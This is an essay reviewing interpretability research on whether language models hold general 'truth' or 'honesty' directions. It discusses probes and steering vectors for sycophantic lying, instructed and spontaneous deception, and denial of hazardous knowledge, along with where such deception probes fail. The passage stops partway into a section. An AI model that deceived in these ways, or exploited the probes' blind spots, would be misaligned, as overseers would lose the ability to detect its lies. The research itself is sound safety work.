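Two honesty directions can also differ because the researchers meant different things by honesty. In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike warned against the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the opposite error, the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ because their names do. His example was intelligence tests and school achievement tests, which he thought measured largely the same ability.

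Two teams may each compute an "honesty" direction but measure different properties. One team might use true and false statements about cities, and the other frank and flattering replies. A low cosine similarity between their directions would therefore not show that the model lacks a single representation of honesty.

### Five meanings of honesty

Researchers label a model's statement as honest for at least five reasons: it is true, the model believes it, it doesn't deceive anyone, it doesn't flatter the user, or an honest character would say it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to lie. The table gives cases in which a statement is honest by some of these five criteria but not by others.

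| Case | True | Believed | Not deceptive | Not flattering | Honest character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that has Australia's capital wrong says it is Sydney | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model writes lines for an honest medieval monk, who says the Sun circles the Earth | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model writes a swindler's false sales pitch for a novel | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
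| A model playing a car dealer says, truthfully, that the car started this morning, to hide that it broke down yesterday | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| At a user's request, a model writes a birthday toast made up of true compliments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Every pair of columns differs in at least one row, so no single direction could track all five properties in every case. The properties mostly coincide in simple data, though. For example, if a model states a well-known fact and nobody has asked it to play a role, the statement is true, believed, not deceptive and in character.

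### One truth direction, then two dimensions

The best early evidence for a general direction concerns only the truth of simple factual statements. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied statements about, for example, which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. It explicitly excluded correct question answering, insincere opinions and compliance. The study therefore doesn't cover a model that says Paris is in Egypt because the user asked for a wrong answer, which the paper would class as compliance.

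They recorded activations in Llama 2 models at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified the Spanish translations as true or false with over 95 per cent accuracy. The probes were not simply detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that would make the statement false. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance on statements like this.

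However, the directions did not all match. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were the same. For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions were opposite in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, at right angles somewhat later, and the same later still.

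Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature could produce this pattern, such as a close association between two words. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". Let t be the part of the activation difference that comes from truth, and a the part that comes from association. The difference between true and false statements is then t + a for affirmative statements and t − a for negated ones. If t and a are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the two differences is

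(|t|² − |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²).

This cosine similarity is close to 1 when the truth part is much longer than the association part, 0 when the two are equally long, and close to −1 when the association part is much longer. A model can therefore have a good truth direction even when the directions computed from two datasets are at right angles or nearly opposite.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, developed this into an account with two directions and tested it in several families of models. One direction separates true from false statements in general, and the other reverses its sign when the statement contains a negation. A detector built on the general direction identified lies in realistic scenarios with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. A reader asked whether the general direction might itself combine more basic features,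 and the reply was that this could not be ruled out.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, repeated the test on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction computed from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where false statements usually scored higher than true ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. By the formula above, the part that reverses with negation was about 1.6 times as long as the general part, so the separation came mostly from a feature other than truth.

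*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) used a different method and found three directions at right angles in Llama 2. One tracks whether the statement is true, another whether it would be true without its "not", and the third whether it contains a "not". Any two of these properties determine the third, but not as a weighted sum, because a statement is true either when it has no "not" and the un-negated version is true, or when it has a "not" and the un-negated version is false. If truth has a direction of its own, the model must have combined the other two properties in an earlier layer. This is good evidence that the model computes the truth of simple statements and doesn't just register familiar pairs of words.

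### "True" and "false" need not be opposites

Nearly all of this work assumes that falsehood is the opposite end of the truth direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, dropped this assumption and added statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which are neither true nor false as far as any model could know. For each of 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they trained three probes, each separating one kind of statement (true, false or invented) from the other two. If the "true" and "false" directions were exact opposites, they would together span one dimension, but they spanned 1.93 by a measure called effective rank.

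This shows that a probe with only two answers is a poor fit for statements about things the model has never encountered. Ordinary truth probes often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence. However, the result doesn't show that truth itself needs two dimensions. Suppose the first number in a toy activation is 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for invented ones, and the second is 3 when the names are familiar and 0 when they aren't. True statements are at (1, 3), false ones at (−1, 3) and invented ones at (0, 0). Subtracting the average of the other two groups from the true group gives a "true" direction of (1.5, 1.5), and doing the same for the false group gives a "false" direction of (−1.5, 1.5). These directions are at right angles, although only the first number represents truth. Both also contain familiarity, because it helps to separate either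 group from the invented statements.

### Correctness on different tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that there is no general truth direction. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, and trained a separate probe on each to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The probes for trivia and general knowledge transferred to one another, but in most other pairings, a probe did much worse than the one trained on the dataset being tested. The best weighted sum of the other six probes also did worse than the dataset's own probe.

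The title overstates how close to orthogonal the probes are. Most cosine similarities were below 0.5, which the researchers describe as near-orthogonal, and one pair was above 0.7. Chance would produce only about 0.01 in a space of this size, so probes with a cosine similarity of 0.4 are clearly related. The researchers also found that probes restricted to a few coordinates used almost entirely different coordinates for different tasks. This is weak evidence for separate directions, because when several coordinates carry the same information, such a probe keeps one and discards the rest more or less arbitrarily.

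Later results show even less agreement between directions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares correctness directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions in five models. Most cosine similarities were below 0.17, and none was above 0.31. Ordinary cosine similarity can understate the agreement between two probes, as the comparison with the covariance-weighted version showed, but the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues report don't depend on any measure of angle.

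These findings conflict less with Marks and Tegmark's than they seem to. Both papers describe a geometry of truth, but Marks and Tegmark studied whether a statement is true and set aside whether the model answered correctly as a different property, which is the one the other paper studied. Treating the two properties as one because they share a name is an example of the jingle fallacy. A model that gets an answer wrong usually lacks the right one, so a correctness probe probably detects signs of uncertainty or difficulty. There is little reason to expect those signs to be the same when a model fails to recall a date as when it makes an arithmetic error.

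Azizian and colleagues also found that a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. This is compatible with separate directions, even though it seems to point to a shared one. Suppose a model's activations consist of three numbers, and correct and incorrect answers differ only in the first number for trivia, the second for arithmetic, and the third for biology. The trivia probe (1, 0, 0) and the arithmetic probe (0, 1, 0) each do no better than chance on the other's task. The combined probe (1, 1, 0) works on both, because the number that separates correct from incorrect answers on one task doesn't differ between them on the other, but it is useless on biology. A probe that works on every task in its training data may therefore be a sum of unrelated directions, and only testing it on a new task can show whether the tasks have anything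 in common.

### The truthfulness spectrum

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. They collected statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They added two kinds of lying and several existing tests in which a model has a reason to deceive, such as a scenario about insider trading.

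For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions and noted its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography in which the user claims relevant expertise and states a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. In the honest comparison cases, the user preferred the answer the model had already given. Because the model agrees with the user in both cases, a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreement.

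In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects false statements, so a true statement counts as a lie.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC in Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | The same kind | Above 0.95 |
| The five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
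| All kinds together | Each kind | About as high as the best single probe |

Probes trained on one of the five truth types worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, so treating these as two kinds of truth may be a case of the jangle fallacy, which is mistaking one thing for two because it has two names. The same probes almost completely failed on the two kinds of lying.

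The expectation-inverted probe's AUROC of 0.28 on the five truth types is below chance, which suggests that the probe relied at least partly on truth itself, with the sign reversed. If it had learned to recognise true statements and call them lies, its AUROC would be near 0. If it had learned only whether a statement fits what the user asked for, its AUROC would be near 1, because the prompt for most of the truth types asks for a fact and only the true statements supply one.

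Ying and colleagues conclude from the last row that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of data fails to find it. The success of joint training shows that one direction can classify all the kinds of data. But that direction cannot represent truth, because it must classify true statements as honest in the ordinary data and as lies after the inverting prompt. It may track whether a statement meets the user's legitimate expectations, which is closer to what people mean by honesty. Or it may be a sum of unrelated directions, like (1, 1, 0) in the example. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because every kind of lie was in the training data.

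Another possible explanation for the sycophancy result is that the model sometimes changed its mind. The label is correct only if the model still believes its first answer, but someone who is unsure of an answer may reasonably change their mind when an expert gives a different one. The model switched in only 8.5 per cent of cases, and less often when it had been confident, which would fit this explanation. If so, truth probes would be right not to flag the switches that were changes of belief. The researchers found similar results when they used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but an expert's opinion could also lead the model to stop believing a correct answer.

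### Counting directions by erasure

Ying and colleagues used repeated erasure to show that directions of different generality coexist. In this method, one trains a probe, removes its direction from every activation, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researchers first trained probes on all the kinds of data together. The first five directions each classified every kind well, and the first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. They then removed these five and several directions shared by some of the truth types, and trained probes on one kind at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate for their own kind and close to chance for the rest.

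They also looked for directions between the two extremes by erasing all the linear information about one truth type and then training new probes on the others. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own type but transferred to only some of the remaining types, depending on which type had been erased.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted directions for deception by repeated erasure. They had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones before the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

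Repeated erasure can find several accurate directions even when the groups differ in only one number, so this result doesn't show that there are a hundred kinds of deception. In the earlier example with two sensors, the groups differed by (3, 0) on average, and the best probe was (1, 2). Removing the direction (1, 2) changes the difference to (2.4, −1.2), which is still about nine-tenths as long. A second probe, along (2, −1), has an AUROC of 0.97, so erasure finds two accurate directions at right angles. Removing the direction of the mean difference instead would give both groups the same average. Logistic regression could then do no better than chance, and the count would be one.

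Given enough data, the difference between the group means accounts for everything that logistic regression can use in a single two-group dataset. The number of rounds therefore depends on the noise and the choice of probe as well as on the model's representation, and so does the number of general directions, which was five. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that repeated erasure is not an ideal way to remove a concept, and say they chose it because it produces several accurate directions. Their domain-specific directions are better evidence of variety, because a direction that works for one kind of data and fails on the others shows that the mean differences point different ways.

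### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested domain-specific directions and a general direction on 1,024 factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the domain-specific directions increased the correct answer's log-probability relative to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a by-product of the specific ones and that only the specific ones influence what the model says.

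The effects are very small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies it by 0.93. Steering mostly raised or lowered the model's confidence in answers it already rated as more likely. On the 10% of questions where the model was most confident, the effects were about 0.10 and −0.11. They were minimal where it initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

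The test also favours directions derived from factual statements, because its questions are factual too. Most of the domain-specific directions came from such statements, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The ranking might be different on a test of whether the model resists a user's mistaken opinion. The experiment therefore supports matching a direction to the behaviour one wants to change more strongly than it supports the claim that general directions have no influence.

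Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment is another reason not to name a direction after its effects. They steered models to treat false statements as true and scored the effect from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model accepts the false statements as confidently as real truths). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference between true and false statements about cities, including their negations, scored 0.85. The mean difference between probable and improbable text, from data containing no true or false statements, scored 0.70. Probability and truth were almost perfectly correlated in the test statements, which were Spanish translations.

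### Sycophancy before and after post-training

The gap between sycophancy and other kinds of dishonesty may come partly from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the truth types and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC fell from 0.74 before post-training to 0.62 after it in Llama-70B, and from 0.74 to 0.59 in Llama-8B. The same pattern appeared in two Qwen models, but only when the probes were trained with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

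They suggest that this change may explain why chat models flatter more than their base models. But the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. Post-training could make models more deferential and, separately, alter how they process a user's biography. Even before post-training, the value was a modest 0.74, so the truth types and sycophancy were never very close.

### Deception with and without instructions

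Most data on deception come from models following instructions to deceive, while developers usually worry about deception that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt described a situation with an incentive to deceive but gave no instruction to do so, and a second model judged whether the reply was honest. Luikham also distinguished fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving out something important).

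The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception, averaged over the tokens of the reply, had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918 at best, and they could not reliably distinguish spontaneous fabrication from spontaneous omission.

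Steering transferred too, but here the instructed directions generally did better. In the spontaneous scenarios, adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 on a scale of 0 to 100, while adding the spontaneous one raised it to 46. When the model was instructed to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction lowered the average from 93 to 7, and subtracting the spontaneous one lowered it to 38.

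The most effective steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, the spontaneous and instructed directions were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.01. Luikham measured these at layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32, where the angles may differ. So these vectors, like those for writing code, may point in unrelated directions and still push the model towards the same behaviour. This would happen if one vector made the model act as though it had an instruction, the other made it act as though it had a motive, and both led to the same later computation.

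Studies also disagree about how well a single probe can detect different kinds of dishonesty. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained only on contextual falsehoods also detected false statements that models made about themselves, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, since the researchers matched probes to kinds after seeing the results. They also found that the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explained 71 per cent of the variation in performance, so some of the apparent differences between kinds of deception may be differences between prompts.

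### What a model knows and whom it is playing

The clearest failures occur when models deny knowing something they know. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers written by open models, includes replies from models asked whether they know how to answer a hazardous question. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of probe on other honest and dishonest answers and tested them on these replies from a Mistral model. Most had an AUROC of about 0.14, meaning they usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on half of these replies reached about 0.95 on the other half, so the activations did contain information that separates the lies from the honest answers.

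An honesty direction might track whether a model is playing an honest character or whether it believes what it says, and Al Zami and colleagues tried to separate these two meanings of honesty. To find a persona direction, they had models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker, and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. To find a knowledge direction, they asked 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denial into the model's reply each time.

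Nearly all the lies in this part of the benchmark are denials, while most of the honest answers are not, so the lies can be identified quite well from the words alone. To control for this, the researchers compared lies with honest denials that had the same wording, such as "I do not know the answer." The last column of the table gives the AUROC that only one random direction in forty exceeds.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
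|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

In every model except Mistral, the persona directions did no better than random ones, so they had mostly been responding to the wording. The knowledge direction did better than random directions in Llama and Mistral and slightly better in Qwen. It failed in Gemma, but that test contained only 34 lies.

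This is suggestive evidence for a separate knowledge direction, but the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, so the direction may instead reflect the kind of question. An ordinary supervised probe did about as well on Llama. In a second test, with models trained to hide a user's gender, the knowledge direction worked by a small margin on Llama and failed on Mistral.

A persona direction can still be useful for steering. Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama towards the deceptive characters in 27 scenarios where it had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact, and its average disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Random directions had no such effect. The steered answers also took on the characters' manner of speaking, so the drop in disclosure may have been a side effect of playing the role. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used one answer per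 scenario and one AI assistant as judge. Still, the result suggests that a direction can make a model more secretive even if it can't be used to detect what the model is hiding.

### One trait with facets?

Several directions could still reflect a single concept of honesty. Psychologists often divide a broad trait into narrower facets. In the HEXACO model, Honesty-Humility consists of sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. People who score high on one facet tend to score high on the others, which is why psychologists treat them as parts of one trait.

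A simple model shows what facets would look like among steering directions. Suppose the direction for each kind of honesty is

d = √r g + √(1 − r) s,

where g is a general direction shared by all the kinds, s is specific to one kind, and g and all the specific directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between any two kinds is then r. If a researcher averages the directions for k kinds, the specific parts partly cancel, and the cosine similarity between the average and a kind she has not yet studied is

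r / √(r + (1 − r)/k).

With r = 0.1, the cosine similarity between the average and a new kind's direction is 0.10 when the average covers one kind, 0.20 for six and 0.29 for forty. It can never exceed √r, or about 0.32, because that is the similarity between g and any one kind's direction. Two directions can therefore look almost unrelated even when a general direction exists, and finding it may take many kinds of data. If the kinds have nothing in common, r is 0 and the average will not work on a new kind, however many kinds it includes.

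This may reconcile some of the conflicting results. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six tasks did not work well on the seventh, but six may be too few. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on more than 40 datasets, and it generalised much better to new tasks than probes trained on one. The model also predicts that a general direction will steer each kind of behaviour less than a direction specific to that kind, as Ying and colleagues found. It doesn't explain why their general direction had the opposite effect.

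Facets should also be stable, since otherwise the parts specific to each one might be noise. Vicidomini computed truth directions for different categories of fact in 14 models, then compared the pattern of angles between these directions across models. The patterns were similar in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement error. This suggests that the differences between categories are real and similarly organised across models.

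Truth of statements is the best candidate for a broad trait with facets, because the directions for definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements transfer to one another. The case is much weaker for honesty as a whole. Spontaneous and instructed deception seem to have much in common, but truth probes were close to chance on sycophancy, and most probes were worse than chance on denied knowledge. Grouping all of these under "honesty" is only a naming choice until a direction trained on some of them works on others it wasn't trained on.

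Psychologists decide whether facets belong together by comparing people, whereas cosine similarities and transfer tests compare prompts within one model. A closer equivalent would be to measure many models and check whether those that fabricate less also flatter less and conceal less. The angles between directions don't show this, because a model could have separate directions for all three and still be consistently honest, and a model with a single shared direction could behave inconsistently.

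## Does a direction measure the trait or something that accompanies it?

Even a direction for one narrow kind of honesty may instead track something that accompanies it in the prompts, such as a careful tone or an instruction. Psychologists have long had the same worry about tests of attributes they can't observe directly, and they still disagree about what it means for such a test to be valid.

### Validity as a network of predictions

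One way to validate a test is to correlate it with a criterion, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with the case where no criterion is good enough. They called the attribute behind such a test a construct. On their view, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and check them.

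In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Their correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The anxiety interpretation is still provisional, because Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

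A network for an honesty direction might include these predictions:

| Prediction | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The score falls when a model hides a fact that nobody told it to hide | The direction tracks an instruction to deceive |
| The score stays the same when someone rewrites an honest answer in a casual tone | It tracks formality |
| The score stays high when the model sincerely states something false | It tracks truth |
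| Adding the direction makes the model disclose more unwelcome facts, with no change in its manner | It tracks an honest-sounding style |

People have to agree on the network of claims that defines a trait before they can agree on whether evidence shows that a test measures it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks on others and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it doesn't. Similarly, the prediction about sincere false statements makes sense only if honesty means saying what one believes.

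Cronbach and Meehl also warn against a test that matches a group label too closely. Intelligence grows during childhood, but they would distrust an intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with age. A probe that perfectly separates honest from dishonest prompts deserves similar suspicion, because a model told to be dishonest will sometimes tell the truth.

In 1995, Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* argued for replacing psychologists' supposedly separate kinds of validity with a single one, which belongs to an interpretation of a score rather than to the test. That validity is threatened when a test misses part of the construct, picks up something irrelevant, or both. A history test picks up something irrelevant, for example, when it demands so much reading that poor readers fail it. Similarly, a direction computed from true and false statements about cities probably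 misses most of honesty, while one computed from role-play prompts probably includes the effect of the role-play instruction.

On this view, there may be good evidence that adding a vector makes the answers more candid but poor evidence that a low score on the same vector means the model is lying. Messick also counts the consequences of using a score as evidence, but bad consequences count against validity only if they come from a flaw in the measure. It would count against validity if a monitor flagged a novelist's requests because the direction tracks dishonest characters, but not if correctly flagging lies slowed down a product, which is a policy problem for the developer.

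### Validity as a cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), rejected this approach. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Evidence helps people find out whether a test is valid, but does not make it valid.

In a later paper, Borsboom, Cramer and Kievit illustrated the difference with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released when things burned. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measurements of phlogiston were valid at first and became invalid when chemists rejected the theory. On the causal account they were never valid, because phlogiston didn't exist. Some writers who keep the term "construct validity" have also come to doubt nomological networks. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*,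 for example, proposes replacing them with theories that researchers judge by how well they explain things.

The causal account of an honesty direction first requires that the model have some property that deserves to be called honesty. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) raises this problem for psychological tests of language models. A model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes an experience of time and a lasting self, which nobody has established in language models. Even consistent answers don't show what the test measures. Lin recommends looking for computational analogues, which keep a construct's role in a theory but allow for a different mechanism. Such an analogue seems easier to define for honesty than for anxiety. Al Zami and colleagues define a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.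 Honesty can then mean still asserting that belief when the model does have a reason to lie, which it can do more or less often whether or not it has feelings.

Under the causal account, however, a score can be valid even if something other than the trait also affects it. Klein's mixed score is T + 0.5N, where T is the trait and N is something that accompanies it. If T exists and changes in it change the score, the score meets both of Borsboom and colleagues' conditions, even though N also changes it. Messick would count N's influence as a threat to validity. Someone who wants to monitor honesty should require a score that changes with honesty and with little else.

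### What successful steering adds

Researchers often use steering to validate their vectors. *Latent Introspection* (2026) computes vectors by contrasting prompts such as "Please talk about cats" with "Please talk about anything". The "cat" vector made the model bring up cats spontaneously, which the paper takes as confirmation that the vectors capture their concepts. *PERSONA* (2026) validates personality vectors similarly, by showing that a trait becomes more pronounced in the model's answers as steering strength increases.

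Cronbach and Meehl would count this as one correct prediction among the many that a network should make. It may be nearly enough to identify a direction for cats, since it is hard to think of another property that would make a model keep mentioning them. But many other properties could make a model's answers seem honest. They discuss a similar problem with coaching. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and her schoolwork, the test may well measure intellectual ability, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. Steering resembles coaching, and a grade from an AI judge resembles the test score. A vector that makes answers sound frank could raise the grade even if the model conceals as much as before.

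Under the causal account, a direction is a valid measure of a trait only if changes in the trait change the score. Steering doesn't test this, because it changes the activation and observes the behaviour. Pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster, but the position of the pedal is a poor measure of speed, because a car can roll downhill with nobody touching it. The hundreds of vectors that made a small model write code may similarly cause the behaviour without measuring it, since nobody has shown that they are present when the model writes code without steering. To show that an honesty direction measures honesty, researchers would have to change the model's honesty by some other means, such as removing a motive to lie, and check that the score changes accordingly.

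Successful steering also doesn't show which version of a trait a vector brings out. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares vectors for "evil" from several extraction methods. All of them mostly produced instrumental evil, meaning harm as a means to an end. But the vector extracted from descriptions brought out more evil driven by wounded pride, while the one extracted from dialogues brought out more evil in the service of ideals and very little sadism. Replacing the AI judge that filtered and graded the answers hardly changed the vectors, but a vector that is reliable in this respect can still represent only one kind of evil.

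### Equally accurate probes, different contents

Probe accuracy can't reveal contamination either. Klein's mixed score gives N a weight of 0.5, but its AUROC would be perfect for any weight α between 0 and 1. If T and N are independent and each is present half the time, N accounts for α²/(1 + α²) of the score's variance. This share is 20 per cent when α is 0.5 and approaches half as α approaches 1, so a score can have a perfect AUROC even when almost half its variance comes from something other than the trait.

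Measuring contamination in real probes requires pairs of texts that differ only in N. In one test, Klein used restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten the opinion of the food but not the opinion of the service, an edit that a probe for service should ignore. In the other tests, a language model made the edits, for example by changing the gender of the person in a short biography. Two AI judges then discarded edits that seemed to change anything else. Klein measures nuisance sensitivity as the average change in the probe's score after an edit to N, divided by the gap between the average scores for the two values of T. At 0 the edits have no net effect, and at 1 they move the score as far as a real change in the trait would.

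Klein trained probes on data in which T and N agreed in 90 per cent of cases, then compared the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe.

| Trait | Accompanying attribute | Best AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen2.5-7B | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
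| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "I" | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

At a nuisance sensitivity of 0.83, rewriting the comments on the food moves the "service" score most of the way from good to bad. Editing the service comments doesn't reveal this problem, because every accurate probe responded to those edits about as strongly as it should. Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't reliably avoid it either, because the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the tests.

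A simple calculation shows where the contamination comes from. Suppose, as in one of Klein's simulations, that an activation is Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which T and N agree. The average of N is then ρ when the trait is present and 1 − ρ when it is absent, so the mean difference is

w = u + (2ρ − 1)v.

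Changing N alone changes the probe's score by w·v, and changing T alone changes it by w·u. The nuisance sensitivity is therefore

(c + 2ρ − 1) / (1 + (2ρ − 1)c).

If the directions are at right angles and ρ is 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.8, close to the value of about 0.75 in Klein's simulation. If ρ is 0.5, so that T and N are uncorrelated in the training data, the sensitivity is c. Balancing the data therefore removes the contamination caused by the correlation, but not any caused by overlap between the two directions.

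The real probes behaved roughly this way. After training on balanced data, the accurate ones had a net sensitivity within 0.08 of zero for gender and for both kinds of product review. For service and food in Qwen, where the two directions overlap considerably (cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.83), it still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Some edits raised the score and others lowered it, so a small average could include larger individual changes. The typical food edit moved the score by about 0.25 up or down, compared with 0.06 for swapping neutral words for synonyms, although the synonym edits were smaller.

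The result for "I" and similar words is the most relevant to steering vectors. In ordinary product reviews, these words are not correlated with whether the review is negative. But when Klein's selection of training data made the two correlate, probes relied on these words at least as much as on negation, which is more common in ordinary negative reviews. An honesty direction can therefore reflect any accidental difference between the honest and dishonest prompts, which researchers usually write themselves.

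The formula for w also suggests that balancing the data helps a steering vector more than it helps a probe. With ρ at 0.5, w equals u, so adding it raises the trait without adding any N. This holds even if u and v overlap, although the same vector used as a probe would then respond to both. With ρ at 0.9, steering adds 0.8 units of N for every unit of the trait. Klein didn't steer with any of the probes, so this is only a prediction from the simplified model.

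A researcher who has labels for N can choose a cleaner probe without editing any text, by testing the candidates only on cases where T and N disagree, such as good service with bad food. In Qwen this lowered the sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced the AUROC by 0.012. When Klein added probes trained after the direction of N had been removed, and chose among them with the same test, the chosen probe had a sensitivity of 0.34. But these methods protect only against attributes that somebody thought to label. The exact figures for the restaurant reviews also depend on the two AI judges, who often disagreed about which edits to accept, though the ranking of the probes stayed much the same whichever edits Klein counted.

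### Two properties that never come apart

Klein's probes had some examples in which the trait and its companion disagreed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the case where there are none, which it calls perfect aliasing. The model plays a game in which the prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1. It should report that number if the user is an ally and the other number if the user is a rival. The model answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial so that no letter always means the same number.

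| User | Secret number | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

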